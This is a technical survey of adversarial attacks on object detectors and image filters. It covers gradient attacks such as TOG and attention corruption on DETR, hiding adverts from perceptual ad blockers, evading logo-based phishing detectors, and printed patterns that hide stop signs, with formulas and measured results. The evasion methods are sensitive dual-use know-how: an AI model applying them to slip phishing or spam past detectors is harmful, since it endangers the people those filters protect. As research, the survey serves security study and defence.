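In a fabrication attack, which makes the detector report an object that isn't there, the content check must confirm that the object is absent rather than present, because a "person" box is false only if the image contains no person. An attacker who only wants to slow the detector down can submit any image, so the setting is unconstrained unless the image must also show some particular content.

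Nguyen and colleagues describe two attacks that exploit non-maximum suppression (NMS). Daedalus raises the scores of candidate boxes while shrinking them and reducing their overlap, so NMS deletes fewer of them and the detector returns many false objects. Phantom Sponges, by Shapira and colleagues, is meant to slow the detector by filling the image with extra candidates that pass the threshold and must be processed by NMS. If NMS compared every pair, 100 candidates would require 4,950 comparisons and 10,000 would require about 50 million. Phantom Sponges would not work on a detector without NMS.

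### The TOG attacks

Chow and colleagues developed a family of attacks called TOG (targeted objectness gradient) that can produce three of the four failures. All of them are forms of projected gradient descent (PGD) and repeat the same step:

x′(t+1) = Π[x′(t) − α · sign(∇L*)]

Here x′(t) is the altered image after t steps, and L* is a loss that measures how far the detector's output is from the one the attacker wants. Each step moves the pixels a small distance α against the gradient, ∇L*, to reduce this loss. The projection Π keeps every pixel within 0.031 of its original value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chow and colleagues used ten steps.

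The choice of L* determines how the detector fails. For vanishing, L* is the objectness loss computed as if the image contained no objects, so reducing it lowers the objectness scores. Fabrication increases the same loss. For mislabelling, the attacker keeps the correct boxes, replaces their labels and reduces the full loss. An untargeted version increases the full loss for the true objects, without aiming for a particular kind of error.

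The usual measure for detectors is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, it ranks the returned boxes by confidence and averages the share that are correct as the detector finds more of the real objects. The mAP is the mean of these averages over all classes, and a perfect detector scores 100. On PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs with 20 classes, the untargeted attack reduced the mAP of all five detectors almost to zero. A YOLOv3 model fell from 83.43 to 0.56, an SSD model from 76.11 to 0.86, and Faster R-CNN from 67.37 to 2.64. On COCO, a larger set with 80 classes, YOLOv3 fell from 54.16 to 3.52. Each attack took less than two seconds per image.

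The vanishing attack reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN to 0.14 and of the YOLOv3 models on VOC to below 0.4, but left the two SSD models at 5.54 and 6.23. A low mAP doesn't identify the kind of failure, since fabrication reduced the same SSD models to 0.57 and 0.50. Chow and colleagues therefore define separate success rates. Their rate for vanishing is the share of boxes detected in the original image that have no sufficiently overlapping box in the altered image. This definition ignores class, so a well-placed box with the wrong label counts as a failed vanishing attack. It also requires the original image, which a content-constrained attacker may not have.

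TOG keeps its changes to an image within a norm bound, which is stricter than a content constraint. A content-constrained attacker who can submit image files could use the same altered images, but could also change a person's clothes or the background, so a detector that withstood TOG might still fail against this attacker. An attacker in front of a camera may have more freedom to change the scene but can't adjust individual pixels, so TOG's success rates don't directly apply to that attacker.

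The effect of the altered images also depends on details of the system. Chow and colleagues optimised images for YOLOv3 at 416 × 416 pixels, which reduced its mAP to 0.56. When they resized the images to 352 × 352 for the same model, the mAP rose to 25.26, compared with 82.71 for unaltered images at that size. Transfer to other detectors was often weak. Images that reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 2.64 barely affected SSD300, whose mAP was still 75.80, although both detectors use the same backbone (the network that extracts features from the image).

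### How five attacks compare

Nguyen and colleagues ran five published attacks under the same conditions, allowing ten steps and a maximum change of 10/255 (about 0.039) per pixel, except that the two attacks using visible patches had no limit on pixel values. Untargeted TOG was the strongest overall. On COCO images, it reduced Faster R-CNN's score from 58.1 to 25.8 and YOLOv3's from 52.8 to 21.7.

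This effect is much smaller than the one Chow and colleagues reported for YOLOv3 on COCO, despite a slightly higher limit. Nguyen and colleagues rewrote TOG for different software and used different trained models, and they warn that their results may differ from the original ones. Their conditions also disadvantaged DPatch, a patch attack whose original version used up to 200,000 steps. It reduced mAP by only 4% to 6%.

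Nguyen and colleagues then used EBAD, a black-box attack that relies on one or more substitute models, to test how well attacks transfer between detectors. Their main comparison covered every pairing of seven detectors on 500 images. When the substitute and target were the same model, EBAD lowered mAP by 43.38% for a YOLOv3 model with a small backbone, 14.85% for a GLIP model (a detector pretrained on images together with text) and only 8.01% for DETR. They concluded that DETR and GLIP were relatively robust.

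The result for DETR is suspicious, however. Changes optimised against RetinaNet lowered DETR's mAP by 8.81%, slightly more than changes optimised against DETR itself. This is a hardness inversion, because an attacker with full knowledge of DETR could have used the RetinaNet images and so should do at least as well. The difference is small, but it suggests that EBAD did not optimise effectively against DETR even with access to it. EBAD also did slightly better with one step than with ten in the tests on Faster R-CNN.

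A further test used four substitute models and more than twenty target detectors. Changes optimised on the substitutes lowered mAP by 25.47% for DETR, 6.33% for the largest GLIP model and 6.06% for the larger of two Grounding DINO models, which also have vision-language pretraining. Random noise of the same maximum size lowered the Grounding DINO model's mAP by 2.45%, so the attack added less than four percentage points. These newer detectors seem to resist changes optimised against older ones, but the test doesn't show how well they would withstand a strong attack designed for them.

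Small objects were easier to attack. For the largest GLIP model, mAP fell by 16.07% on objects smaller than 32 × 32 pixels and by 4.31% on those larger than 96 × 96. Nguyen and colleagues found no research specifically on attacking or defending small objects.

### Newer attacks on newer detectors

TOG has difficulty with detectors that lack the components it was designed around. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) say in *NumbOD* that it can't attack Sparse R-CNN, for example. Their own attack uses only the final boxes and class scores. It pulls the boxes towards the top left corner of the image, lowers the scores of the correct classes and raises the score for "background". It also concentrates the changes in fine texture. With changes limited to 8/255 per pixel, it reduced the average precision of nine detectors on COCO, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, from between 47 and 61 to between 0.27 and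 5.49. The score of Deformable DETR, a transformer, fell from 60.79 to 1.69.

Most of this effect came from changing the class scores. The full attack reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 0.38. Removing the part that moves the boxes raised the mAP only to 0.41, while removing the part that changes the class scores raised it to 8.67. Removing either of the two texture terms made almost no difference.

*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer test of DETR. It targets the encoder, which represents the image as a grid of positions. For each position, the encoder calculates attention weights that determine how much information to take from every other position. The simplest version of the attack adjusts the image's pixels to push these weights toward equality at positions inside detected objects, so that each receives the same average of the whole image. It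 does not use the detector's boxes while adjusting the pixels.

With ten steps and a limit of 8/255, this reduced DETR from 42.1 to 0.97. Random noise of the same maximum size left it at 39.9. AFOG, a 2025 attack that also targets detection transformers, had reduced the same model to 4.1. In the same comparison, EBAD left it at 34.9 with a slightly higher limit. DETR therefore appeared robust in the survey largely because the attack was weak.

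Jayasundara and colleagues obtained similar results with eight models from the DETR family. The largest, with over a billion parameters, kept the most performance but still fell from 62.1 to 11.56. They also tried reversing, shuffling and concentrating the attention weights in DETR, and its mAP fell below 3 each time. They conclude that the weakness lies in attention itself. That may be right, but the altered pixels first pass through the backbone and may also damage the image features it produces. The experiments do not separate the two effects. Jayasundara and colleagues did not test GLIP or Grounding DINO, so EBAD is still the only source for the low figures on those models.

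Researchers disagree about when an attack transfers. Chow and colleagues found that a shared backbone was not enough, while Nguyen and colleagues found that it usually helped. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports transfer between models with similar architectures, and between backbones of the same type but different depths. Jayasundara and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Images optimised against DETR reduced the score of DINO, a later detector in the same family with the same type of backbone, from 49.2 to 12.19. Most attacks optimised against other kinds of detector left DETR's score between 12.7 and 28.6, even with larger changes to the images. Being able to guess a detector's general design therefore helps an attacker considerably.

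Patch attacks are closer to content-constrained attacks, because the attacker can change part of the image completely. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes patches that an attacker can optimise using only a detector's output scores. The patches strongly suppressed detections by YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and had a substantial effect on YOLOS, a transformer.

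Patches designed for another task can also lower a detector's accuracy somewhat. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested patches made for image classifiers on object detectors. The patches alone lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN only from 36.88 to 33.62, but adding ordinary image noise brought it down to 20.89. With patches and noise together, YOLOv11 fell from 45.66 to 25.54.

### Moving one object can hide another

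An attacker may be able to fool a detector without optimising anything. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut objects out of photographs and pasted them into others at many positions. In their main example, they moved an elephant around a picture of a living room and ran a version of Faster R-CNN on each image. At some positions the detector missed the elephant, and at one it labelled the elephant a chair. Detections of other objects also changed, including some objects that the elephant did not overlap. The detector missed a cup and a book at some positions, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

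To measure how common this was, Rosenfeld and colleagues took 29 images and moved a pasted object across each in steps of five pixels. They matched the detector's boxes for the other objects with those from the original image, and counted a position as affected if the average overlap fell below 0.5. A missing or extra box lowered this average. They found that 20.6% of positions were affected. Occlusion explained part of this, but when they counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the original detections, the figure was still 4.5%.

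The 4.5% figure includes boxes that moved or changed class, so it isn't a success rate for vanishing attacks. It also comes from positions chosen without regard to the result. At that rate, an attacker who tried 1,000 positions clear of the other objects would find about 45 that changed something, and could choose the most useful one. The content constraint allows this as long as the required object remains present and visible.

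Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several explanations. NMS could spread a local change. If the pasted object partly hides object A, the detector may lose A's box, and a box for object B that NMS had previously deleted may then survive. A chain of such changes could reach objects some distance away. The errors may also come from the pasted objects' unnaturally sharp edges or from unlikely combinations, such as an elephant among books. However, similar errors occurred when the researchers copied an object to another place in its own photograph, so unfamiliar combinations can't be the whole explanation.

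Detectors also use image features from outside the object. In one test by Rosenfeld and colleagues, YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. The label did not change when they blanked out everything outside the cat's box, but it became "cat" when they also blanked out everything inside the box except the cat. Adding random noise outside the box then changed the label to "dog". The cat's pixels were the same throughout, so an attacker could sometimes change an object's label without touching the object.

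## What happens when the required content is an advert, a logo or a message on a screen?

An attacker who publishes a web page or emails an image creates much or all of the model's input. Because the content is a message for a human reader, the attacker can change anything that doesn't stop the reader from understanding or believing it. Researchers have hidden adverts from ad blockers with changes too faint to notice, while criminals get fake login pages past detectors with changes that anyone could see. How much an attacker can change depends on the reader. An accomplice wants the content and will tolerate obvious damage to it, a target has to be persuaded or deceived, and a bystander only needs to be able to tell what the picture shows.

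### Image spam

Spammers who put an advert into an attached image usually draw the whole picture themselves. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a real example, which was made without a starting image and looks nothing like a photograph with a little noise added.

As with text spam, the recipient must be able to read the offer. The recipient is a target, but doesn't have to mistake the advert for anything else.

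Gilmer and colleagues also describe an attacker who wants to harass someone by posting compromising images of them on social media, and has to get the images past an automatic filter. The bystanders who see the images neither help the attacker nor need to be deceived, but they must be able to recognise the victim, so the attacker has to preserve that person's likeness. This constraint, called content-preserving perturbation, is stricter than the spammer's.

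Spam filtering is a repeated game, which can help the filter's operator. If spammers generate images by a method that doesn't depend on the filter, the operator can collect examples and train a new filter to recognise them. This advantage disappears if the spammers adjust their method to each new filter.

Research on image filters often requires changes to an image to be imperceptible, although spammers don't need them to be. Shumilin (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against On-Device Violent Image Classification Deep Learning Models*, calls imperceptibility a key consideration because a visibly altered image might be filtered out or might not have the intended effect on a viewer. The risk of filtering applies only if the service also checks for tampering. The effect depends on the viewer, who can still see a violent scene in odd colours.

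### How an ad blocker finds adverts

Most ad blockers rely on shared lists of web addresses and pieces of page code associated with adverts. Publishers respond by changing the code. A perceptual ad blocker instead looks for what a person would see on the screen.

Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, divide perceptual blockers into three designs:

- Element-based blockers take individual images from the page's code and look for the AdChoices logo, a small icon that many ad networks use to mark adverts.
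- Frame-based blockers classify a picture of each frame, a window in the page that often holds content from another site.
- Page-based blockers run an object detector on a screenshot of the whole page, then cover each advert it finds or remove the page element behind it.

Adblock Plus, a maker of ad blockers, took the page-based approach in its Sentinel project, training a YOLOv3 detector on screenshots of Facebook. Sentinel was unreleased, so Tramèr and colleagues trained their own YOLOv3 model to find adverts on news sites. In 20 unaltered screenshots, their model missed 6 of 30 adverts and reported 2 that didn't exist.

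A publisher writes the page but can't alter an advert that an ad network delivers in a separate frame. The ad network controls only the inside of that frame, and neither knows exactly what the other will display. Most attacks on image models assume an attacker who controls every pixel, but here each attacker controls part of the screenshot and has to allow for changes in the rest.

### Hiding adverts from the blocker

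Tramèr and colleagues therefore searched for a single alteration that would work on many pages. If x is a screenshot and δ is the alteration, x ⊙ δ is the screenshot after the attacker has applied δ to the part they control. The attack minimises the following loss, added up over a set of training pages:

L(x ⊙ δ) = Σ_b max(conf_b(x ⊙ δ) − (τ − κ), 0)

The sum covers all 10,647 of the detector's candidate boxes. The score of box b is conf_b, the detection threshold τ is 0.5, and κ is a safety margin. A box contributes nothing once its score falls below τ − κ, so the attack concentrates on the boxes through which the detector could still detect an advert. The loss reaches zero only when no box scores above the threshold.

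With this method, a publisher could hide every advert in the test screenshots from the detector by laying a nearly transparent pattern over the page. Tramèr and colleagues computed the pattern from 200 screenshots of other news sites, and it took up only 20 kilobytes. Another attack also succeeded every time, though it changed only a strip of white background below the advert on BBC pages, by at most 3/255 per pixel. Changes outside the advert can work because the detector uses the whole screenshot to place each box.

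In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, an ad network that altered only its own adverts on BBC pages evaded the detector 95% of the time according to the paper's results table, and 100% according to its text. They found it hard to make one alteration that worked for every advert on every site, because their detector relied partly on page layout. They also attacked six element-based and frame-based classifiers, with a 100% success rate against each.

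These tests were small, and the page-based results come from a model that imitated Sentinel. The tests show that such a detector can be beaten under realistic limits on what each party controls, but the percentages could differ for a commercial product.

Publishers can also exploit false alarms to find out whether a visitor is using a blocker. They include a harmless page element that the detector mistakes for an advert, then check whether it disappears. A specially designed footer caused false detections on 19 of 20 pages. In another demonstration, an image posted by one Facebook user made the detector draw an advert box around a different user's post, which the blocker would then hide. The attacker doesn't need to show anything to the bystanders who would have read that post, so this attack has no payload.

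The approach also works on audio. AdblockRadio is a radio player that uses a neural network to recognise adverts by their sound and then lowers the volume or changes the station. Tramèr and colleagues added nearly inaudible noise to the adverts in AdblockRadio's demonstration podcast, and the player no longer detected them.

### How much a publisher can change

An advert that gets past an ad blocker reaches people who installed the blocker to avoid adverts. The publisher doesn't need to disguise the advert as something else, and regulations in the United States and elsewhere require adverts to be clearly recognisable. Tramèr and colleagues assume that publishers and ad networks follow these rules and don't want to spoil the page for visitors, so the advert must stay legible and recognisable as an advert, and the page must still work.

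Tramèr and colleagues argue that ad blocking fits the usual small-perturbation setting perfectly, and present it as an exception to Gilmer and colleagues' criticism of that setting. An ad network has to display the campaign its client bought, so it can't keep trying new adverts until one evades the blocker. It also doesn't want users to notice any change.

This argument works well for the ad network, which does have a starting point, but it is weaker for the publisher, who can redesign everything around the advert. The publisher's task is closer to a content constraint in which somebody else supplies the payload. Even an ad network that wants its changes to go unnoticed doesn't need to keep them small under a norm. One successful attack added up to three transparent rows or columns to the AdChoices logo, which changed the image file but not its appearance on the page. Tramèr and colleagues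 describe a small norm as sufficient for imperceptibility, which leaves room for other invisible changes.

### Why the blocker has to decide quickly

A perceptual blocker runs in the user's browser, where it has access to the finished page and can hide parts of it. It has to work in close to real time because the user is waiting to read the page. On a desktop processor, the detector built by Tramèr and colleagues could process 1.5 screenshots per second after shrinking them to 416 × 416 pixels. A text-recognition method took a tenth of a second per image, which added up to 14 seconds on some sites. Percival is a frame-based blocker built into a browser, and its developers reported that an optimised version added less than 0.2 seconds to the time needed to display a page.

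The attacker can spend days preparing an alteration and then use it on thousands of pages. The ad blocker runs on the user's computer, so the attacker can download a copy and study it, which makes this a white-box setting. A slower, more thorough model might resist some attacks, but it would delay every page for every user. Developers could retrain the model on known attacks, but retraining takes far more effort than generating a new attack.

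A blocker also can't solve the problem by hiding everything that might be an advert, because it would remove menus and articles too, and publishers can deliberately trigger such errors. Detecting that someone has tampered with a page isn't enough either. The tampering could be meant to disguise an advert or to cause a false alarm, and the blocker would have to respond differently in each case.

### Matching logos to catch phishing pages

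A phishing page imitates the website of a bank or another company so that visitors enter their passwords or account details. The attacker builds the entire page but usually can't put it at the company's real web address. Logo-based detectors look for pages that display a company's logo at an address that doesn't belong to it.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Phishpedia*, describe a system that does this in three steps. It takes a screenshot and uses Faster R-CNN to draw boxes around logos and input fields. It keeps the logo with the highest confidence score and converts it into a list of 2,048 numbers, v. It then compares v with the corresponding list w for each logo in a reference collection, using cosine similarity:

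sim(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

The similarity is higher when the two lists follow the same pattern. If the similarity exceeds a set threshold for some brand, and the page's address isn't one of that brand's known addresses, Phishpedia reports the page as phishing and names the brand. If no logo matches, it treats the page as harmless.

For the logo comparison, Lin and colleagues trained a network to classify logos from 2,341 brands, then removed its final layers and used the remaining network to produce v. They rejected an ordinary classifier with one label per brand because it would have to assign every logo to a brand it knew, including the logos of companies it had never seen, and this would cause many false alarms. It would also need retraining whenever somebody added a brand. The reference collection doesn't have to be very large, because the 100 most imitated brands accounted for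 95.8% of about 30,000 phishing pages the team examined.

In a 30-day trial on newly registered web certificates, Phishpedia found 1,704 phishing pages. Of these, 1,133 had not been reported by any of the security tools combined in the VirusTotal service. A logo alone can be misleading, though, because many honest websites display the Facebook or Google logo on their login buttons. PhishIntention, a successor to Phishpedia, also checks whether a page asks for login details. Liu, Lin and colleagues report in *Inferring Phishing Intention via Webpage Appearance and Dynamics* that PhishIntention found 1,942 new phishing pages with 139 false alarms, while the best earlier system found a similar number with 1,033 false alarms.

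### Tests on real phishing pages

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested these systems on a much larger collection of 451,514 phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023, imitating 270 brands. They retrained the detectors with the same reference images and measured false alarms on 2,500 archived snapshots of genuine websites. The detection rates below are for a reference collection they had updated with newer logos and screenshots.

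| Detector | What it compares | Detected, brands in the collection | Detected, all brands | False alarms on genuine pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | Logo | 88.0% | 70.5% | 16.2% |
| PhishIntention | Logo, after checking for a login form | 66.2% | 52.7% | 0% |
| Involution | Logo | 84.8% | 66.7% | 4.0% |
| PhishZoo | Logo against whole screenshot, plus keywords | 86.4% | 86.3% | 93.9% |
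| VisualPhishNet | Whole screenshot | 40.6% | 41.3% | 13.5% |
| EMD | Whole screenshot | 31.3% | 30.3% | 26.4% |

PhishZoo's high detection rate is meaningless because it reported nearly every page as phishing. Phishpedia, a logo-based system, missed about one phishing page in eight even for brands in its collection. With the older collection of reference logos it missed one in four, so outdated logos explained about half of those misses.

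Ji and colleagues grouped pages of similar appearance and took at most 1,000 from each group. This was a sensible way to test variety, but it gives unusual designs more weight than they have on the web, so these percentages don't estimate how many phishing attempts a detector would stop in daily use. A detector that handles the most common designs well would do better in practice than it did in this test.

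PhishIntention had no false alarms but missed many more phishing pages. In a smaller sample with one page from each group, 2,155 of the 4,190 pages had no login form that it could recognise. Some phishing pages show a QR code for the visitor to scan instead. PhishIntention's design relies on phishing pages having a login form, which defines the payload too narrowly because an attacker can use any method that obtains the victim's details.

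Ji and colleagues also examined 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors, and sorted the misses of the four logo-based detectors by cause. For Phishpedia, 73.6% of the misses involved a visible difference from the reference logo. The largest group, at 19.4% of all misses, used logos that the company had since replaced or that were otherwise missing from the reference collection. Many of these attackers may have simply copied a logo that wasn't in the collection, without trying to evade the detector. Other pages had different colours, backgrounds or lettering, or no logo at all. One fake Facebook login page spelled the company's name in capitals and in a different typeface.

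The remaining 26.4% had logos that looked much like the real ones. After setting aside pages that had failed another of the detector's checks, Ji and colleagues measured similarity scores for 206 of this group, and 190 scored between 0.6 and the threshold of 0.83. They suggest attackers may be designing logos to score just below the threshold. This is possible, but any logo the detector misses must score below the threshold, and a blurred or badly compressed copy could easily score in the same wide range.

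### Altered logos

Ji and colleagues tested altered logos directly by changing the logos in screenshots of 110 brands' websites. In the tests that kept the brand's real web address, Phishpedia flagged only 13.9% of the altered pages. A detector that checks addresses should let these pages through, because a page at a company's own address isn't phishing, but Ji and colleagues treat the low rate as a weakness.

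Their tests with lookalike addresses are more informative. Phishpedia detected 67.7% of pages with unaltered logos, 58.8% of those with subtle, computed perturbations and 53.0% of those with visible changes. Among the visible changes, rescaling the logo made no real difference, while removing it reduced detection to 11.4%. PhishIntention detected fewer pages in all three groups but showed the same pattern, with rates of 23.9%, 21.0% and 18.6%.

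These tests ran each altered screenshot through the complete detector. Most earlier work tested the individual neural networks, so it was hard to tell how an attack would affect the whole system (Roh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025). A logo that fools the comparison network might still not hide the page if another step catches it, and a logo that the object detector misses never reaches the comparison.

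### What the victim has to believe

The constraint is stricter for a phishing page than for image spam, whose readers can recognise it as spam and still buy something. A phishing page must persuade visitors that it belongs to the company it imitates, and it must collect their details. It doesn't need an accurate logo, or any logo, if the rest of the page is convincing.

The content check is also a matter of degree, because an attacker sends the same link to many people and needs to deceive only some of them. Suppose the attacker sends it to 1,000 people. If an accurate copy of a login page deceives 10% of the people who see it, but a detector blocks it for 90% of recipients, it deceives 10 of the 100 people who see it. If a clumsier copy deceives only 5% of viewers, but the detector blocks it for just 20% of recipients, it deceives 40 of the 800 people who see it, so the attacker gains from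 using the less believable page.

Measuring whether an altered phishing page still works requires tests on people as well as on detectors. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, studied how people respond to real phishing pages that evade detection, and Yuan, Hao and colleagues, in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, studied how users perceive such pages. Ji and colleagues summarise this research as showing that altered pages threaten people as well as detectors. But their own figures for altered logos measure only the detector, and some of the visible changes might put off so many victims that they would be useless to an attacker.

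Attackers can also exploit the difference between human visitors and programs. Some phishing sites show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, before they display the fake login page. The victim unknowingly helps the attacker by solving the puzzle, but a detector that can't solve it never reaches the login page. In *PhishDecloaker*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues built a system that solves these puzzles, and in a 30-day field study it found 7.6% more phishing sites.

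### What attackers do and what papers assume

Much of the research on adversarial examples assumes an attacker who calculates gradients, which show how each small change to an input affects the model's output. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for such attackers in practice. They found no incident in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, that resulted from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, drawn mainly from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE, but one of its categories covers attacks that academics carried out without malice.

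Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. When the researchers examined a small subset of the rest, they found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

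This is good evidence that simple methods work against modern detectors, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. The 9,000 pages were those the detector could not classify confidently, and a successful gradient attack could make it confidently classify a page as harmless, so no expert would see that page. The presentation of the paper concludes "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

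Attackers also get less information from real systems than many papers assume. Facebook's spam detection, another of the paper's case studies, combines machine learning with other methods in several layers. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale activity, including repeated probing, and few events reach the deep learning model at the bottom. The final decision draws on several layers and may come later, so a spammer can't easily tell which model rejected a message or why. An attack that would defeat the bottom model fails if an earlier layer blocks the account.

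A public contest in 2021 provides a rare measurement of human skill. Participants had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, both relying only on their knowledge of the field. However, the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. The query count leaves out the time people spent, which a criminal would also have to pay for.

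Researchers seldom count that time. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, just three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022), an earlier study, tested phishing detectors against twelve attacks and concentrated on those that need few resources, which criminals would be more likely to try. The realistic attacks reduced performance by 3% to 10%, and the most realistic ones did not affect some detectors. These effects are modest, but an attack that needs almost no resources may still be worth using.

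Gradient attacks would make the most sense against ad blockers, because the attacker can download the model, has money at stake and can reuse one pattern on every page. But the methods that Tramèr and colleagues observed in actual use were simpler. In 2018, Facebook kept rewriting the code behind its "Sponsored" label so that blockers would miss it, while the label looked the same to users. It also put hidden copies of the label into ordinary posts so that blockers would remove those posts by mistake. Both methods work only on blockers that read a page's code. Against a blocker that analyzes only the rendered page, Facebook would need to change what appears on the screen, and the faint patterns would then be useful.

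## Can a road sign stay readable to people and be missed by a detector?

A road sign can stay readable to people while a detector misses it. In tests from 2018, Faster R-CNN almost never recognised, in video from a moving car, stop signs printed with adversarial patterns that left the white lettering intact. However, the patterns were large and obvious, and they often failed against other detectors. It is also unclear why an attacker would use them, since anyone can put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down.

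### From the printer to the camera

Someone who alters a road sign controls only the sign, whereas an attacker who publishes a web page controls many of the pixels that reach the model. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and daylight changes with the hour and the weather. The camera adds noise and records the sign at a different size and angle in every frame as the car approaches. A pattern that causes the detector to miss the sign in one photograph may fail after any of these changes.

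The standard solution is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed for classifiers. It averages the attacker's objective over many simulated conditions:

maximise E[log P(y′ | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))], with t drawn from T

Here x is the original object, x′ is the altered one and y′ is the label the attacker wants. T is a range of viewing conditions, and each t is one combination of them, such as a slight rotation, a smaller size and dimmer light. E is the average over these combinations. The first term rewards patterns that produce the label y′ under many conditions. The second penalises the visible difference d between the altered and original objects, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The algorithm can't calculate the exact average, so at each step it draws a fresh sample of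 conditions and adjusts x′ to improve the average over that sample.

Suppose one pattern lowers a detector's stop-sign score to 0.01 at 10 metres but leaves it at 0.90 at 20 and 30 metres, while another lowers it to 0.20 at all three distances. The average scores are about 0.60 and 0.20, so EOT would select the second pattern. With a detection threshold of 0.25, the second pattern hides the sign at all three distances, while the first hides it only at 10 metres.

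Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern optimised in this way and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, something else in 16 and a turtle in 2. They also found that making a pattern work across a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object. T only approximates the real world, and a pattern may fail under conditions that its designer left out.

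### Printability and smoothness

Two further terms help a pattern survive printing and distance. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, used both in an attack on the detector YOLO v2:

minimise λ · TV(M·δ) + NPS(M·δ) + E[J(x + t(M·δ))]

In this formula, δ is the pattern, and the mask M confines it to part of the sign. J is the highest stop-sign probability among the detector's 1,805 candidate boxes. When J falls below the detection threshold, the stop-sign probability of every box is below it too.

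NPS is the non-printability score, which Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, introduced for attacks on face recognition. In one common version, it takes each colour p in the pattern, finds the closest colour c that a printer can produce, and adds up the differences:

NPS = Σ_p min_c |p − c|

The score is zero if the printer can reproduce every colour exactly.

TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

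TV(δ) = Σ_{i,j} ( |δ_{i+1,j} − δ_{i,j}| + |δ_{i,j+1} − δ_{i,j}| )

A fine checkerboard has a higher total variation than a few large patches of colour. From far away, several printed dots merge into one camera pixel, so fine detail disappears. Eykholt and colleagues first tried an ordinary norm penalty, but it gave pixelated patterns that worked less well, particularly at a distance. The total variation term made the patterns smoother and made them work from farther away.

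### Early failures

The first attempts to hide stop signs from detectors failed. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) describes printing altered signs, simulating a car driving past them and checking how often YOLO detected them. It concludes that physical attacks on a detector are ineffective, probably because the distance to the sign keeps changing.

Evtimov, Eykholt and others had made stop signs that fooled a classifier. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) reports that YOLO and Faster R-CNN detected these signs in videos about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues attributed the difference to how Evtimov's team had prepared images for the classifier. The team had cropped each picture to the sign and resized it to 32 × 32 pixels, which removes most of the effect of distance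 and angle. A detector has to place its own box around the sign and rarely places it exactly, so the pattern's position within the box varies slightly. Lu and colleagues said there was no evidence that any pattern could fool a detector despite all these variations, but they did not claim that detectors were immune.

Three members of the team soon produced such a pattern themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each video. They marked the corners of every sign by hand so that software could apply the same pattern to all of them, and then reduced Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score over the frames from 12 of the videos. Hiding the sign in all the frames took a drastic change to its appearance, even with a penalty for departing from the original, although a tiny change was enough to hide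 it in a single image. When they applied three such patterns digitally to test videos, Faster R-CNN detected the sign in 1 of 62 frames.

The printed versions did much worse. Lu and colleagues attached each one to a real sign, drove past it and compared it with an unaltered sign nearby.

| Printed pattern | Faster R-CNN detected the altered sign | Faster R-CNN detected the unaltered sign |
|---|---|---|
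| First | 65% of frames | 58% |
| Second | 43% | 48% |
| Third, the most extreme | 37% | 74% |

Only the third pattern had a clear effect. The comparison with the unaltered sign probably understates it, because the unaltered sign was smaller (20 inches across, versus 30) and smaller signs are harder to detect. But the effect depended on distance and background. Faster R-CNN detected the sign with the third pattern in 16% of frames from far and medium distances and in 81% of those from nearby. It also detected the sign less often against trees (17%) than against the sky (49%). Lu and colleagues suggest the pattern may have had too little contrast with the trees. If so, it worked partly as camouflage, which could also make the sign harder for people to see.

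To test transfer, Lu and colleagues ran another detector, YOLO 9000, on the same images. It easily detected signs with the tiny single-image changes. Large patterns applied digitally fooled it about half the time. In the drive-by videos, it detected the first printed sign in 83% of frames and the third in 50%. Patterns confined to a small area of the sign rarely fooled even Faster R-CNN.

### ShapeShifter

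*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) uses EOT to attack Faster R-CNN and leaves the sign easier to read. The team let the pattern change only the red part of the sign. The red area could change a great deal, but the white lettering stayed intact and had enough contrast for a person to read. The team judged the signs easy to recognise but did not test this on drivers.

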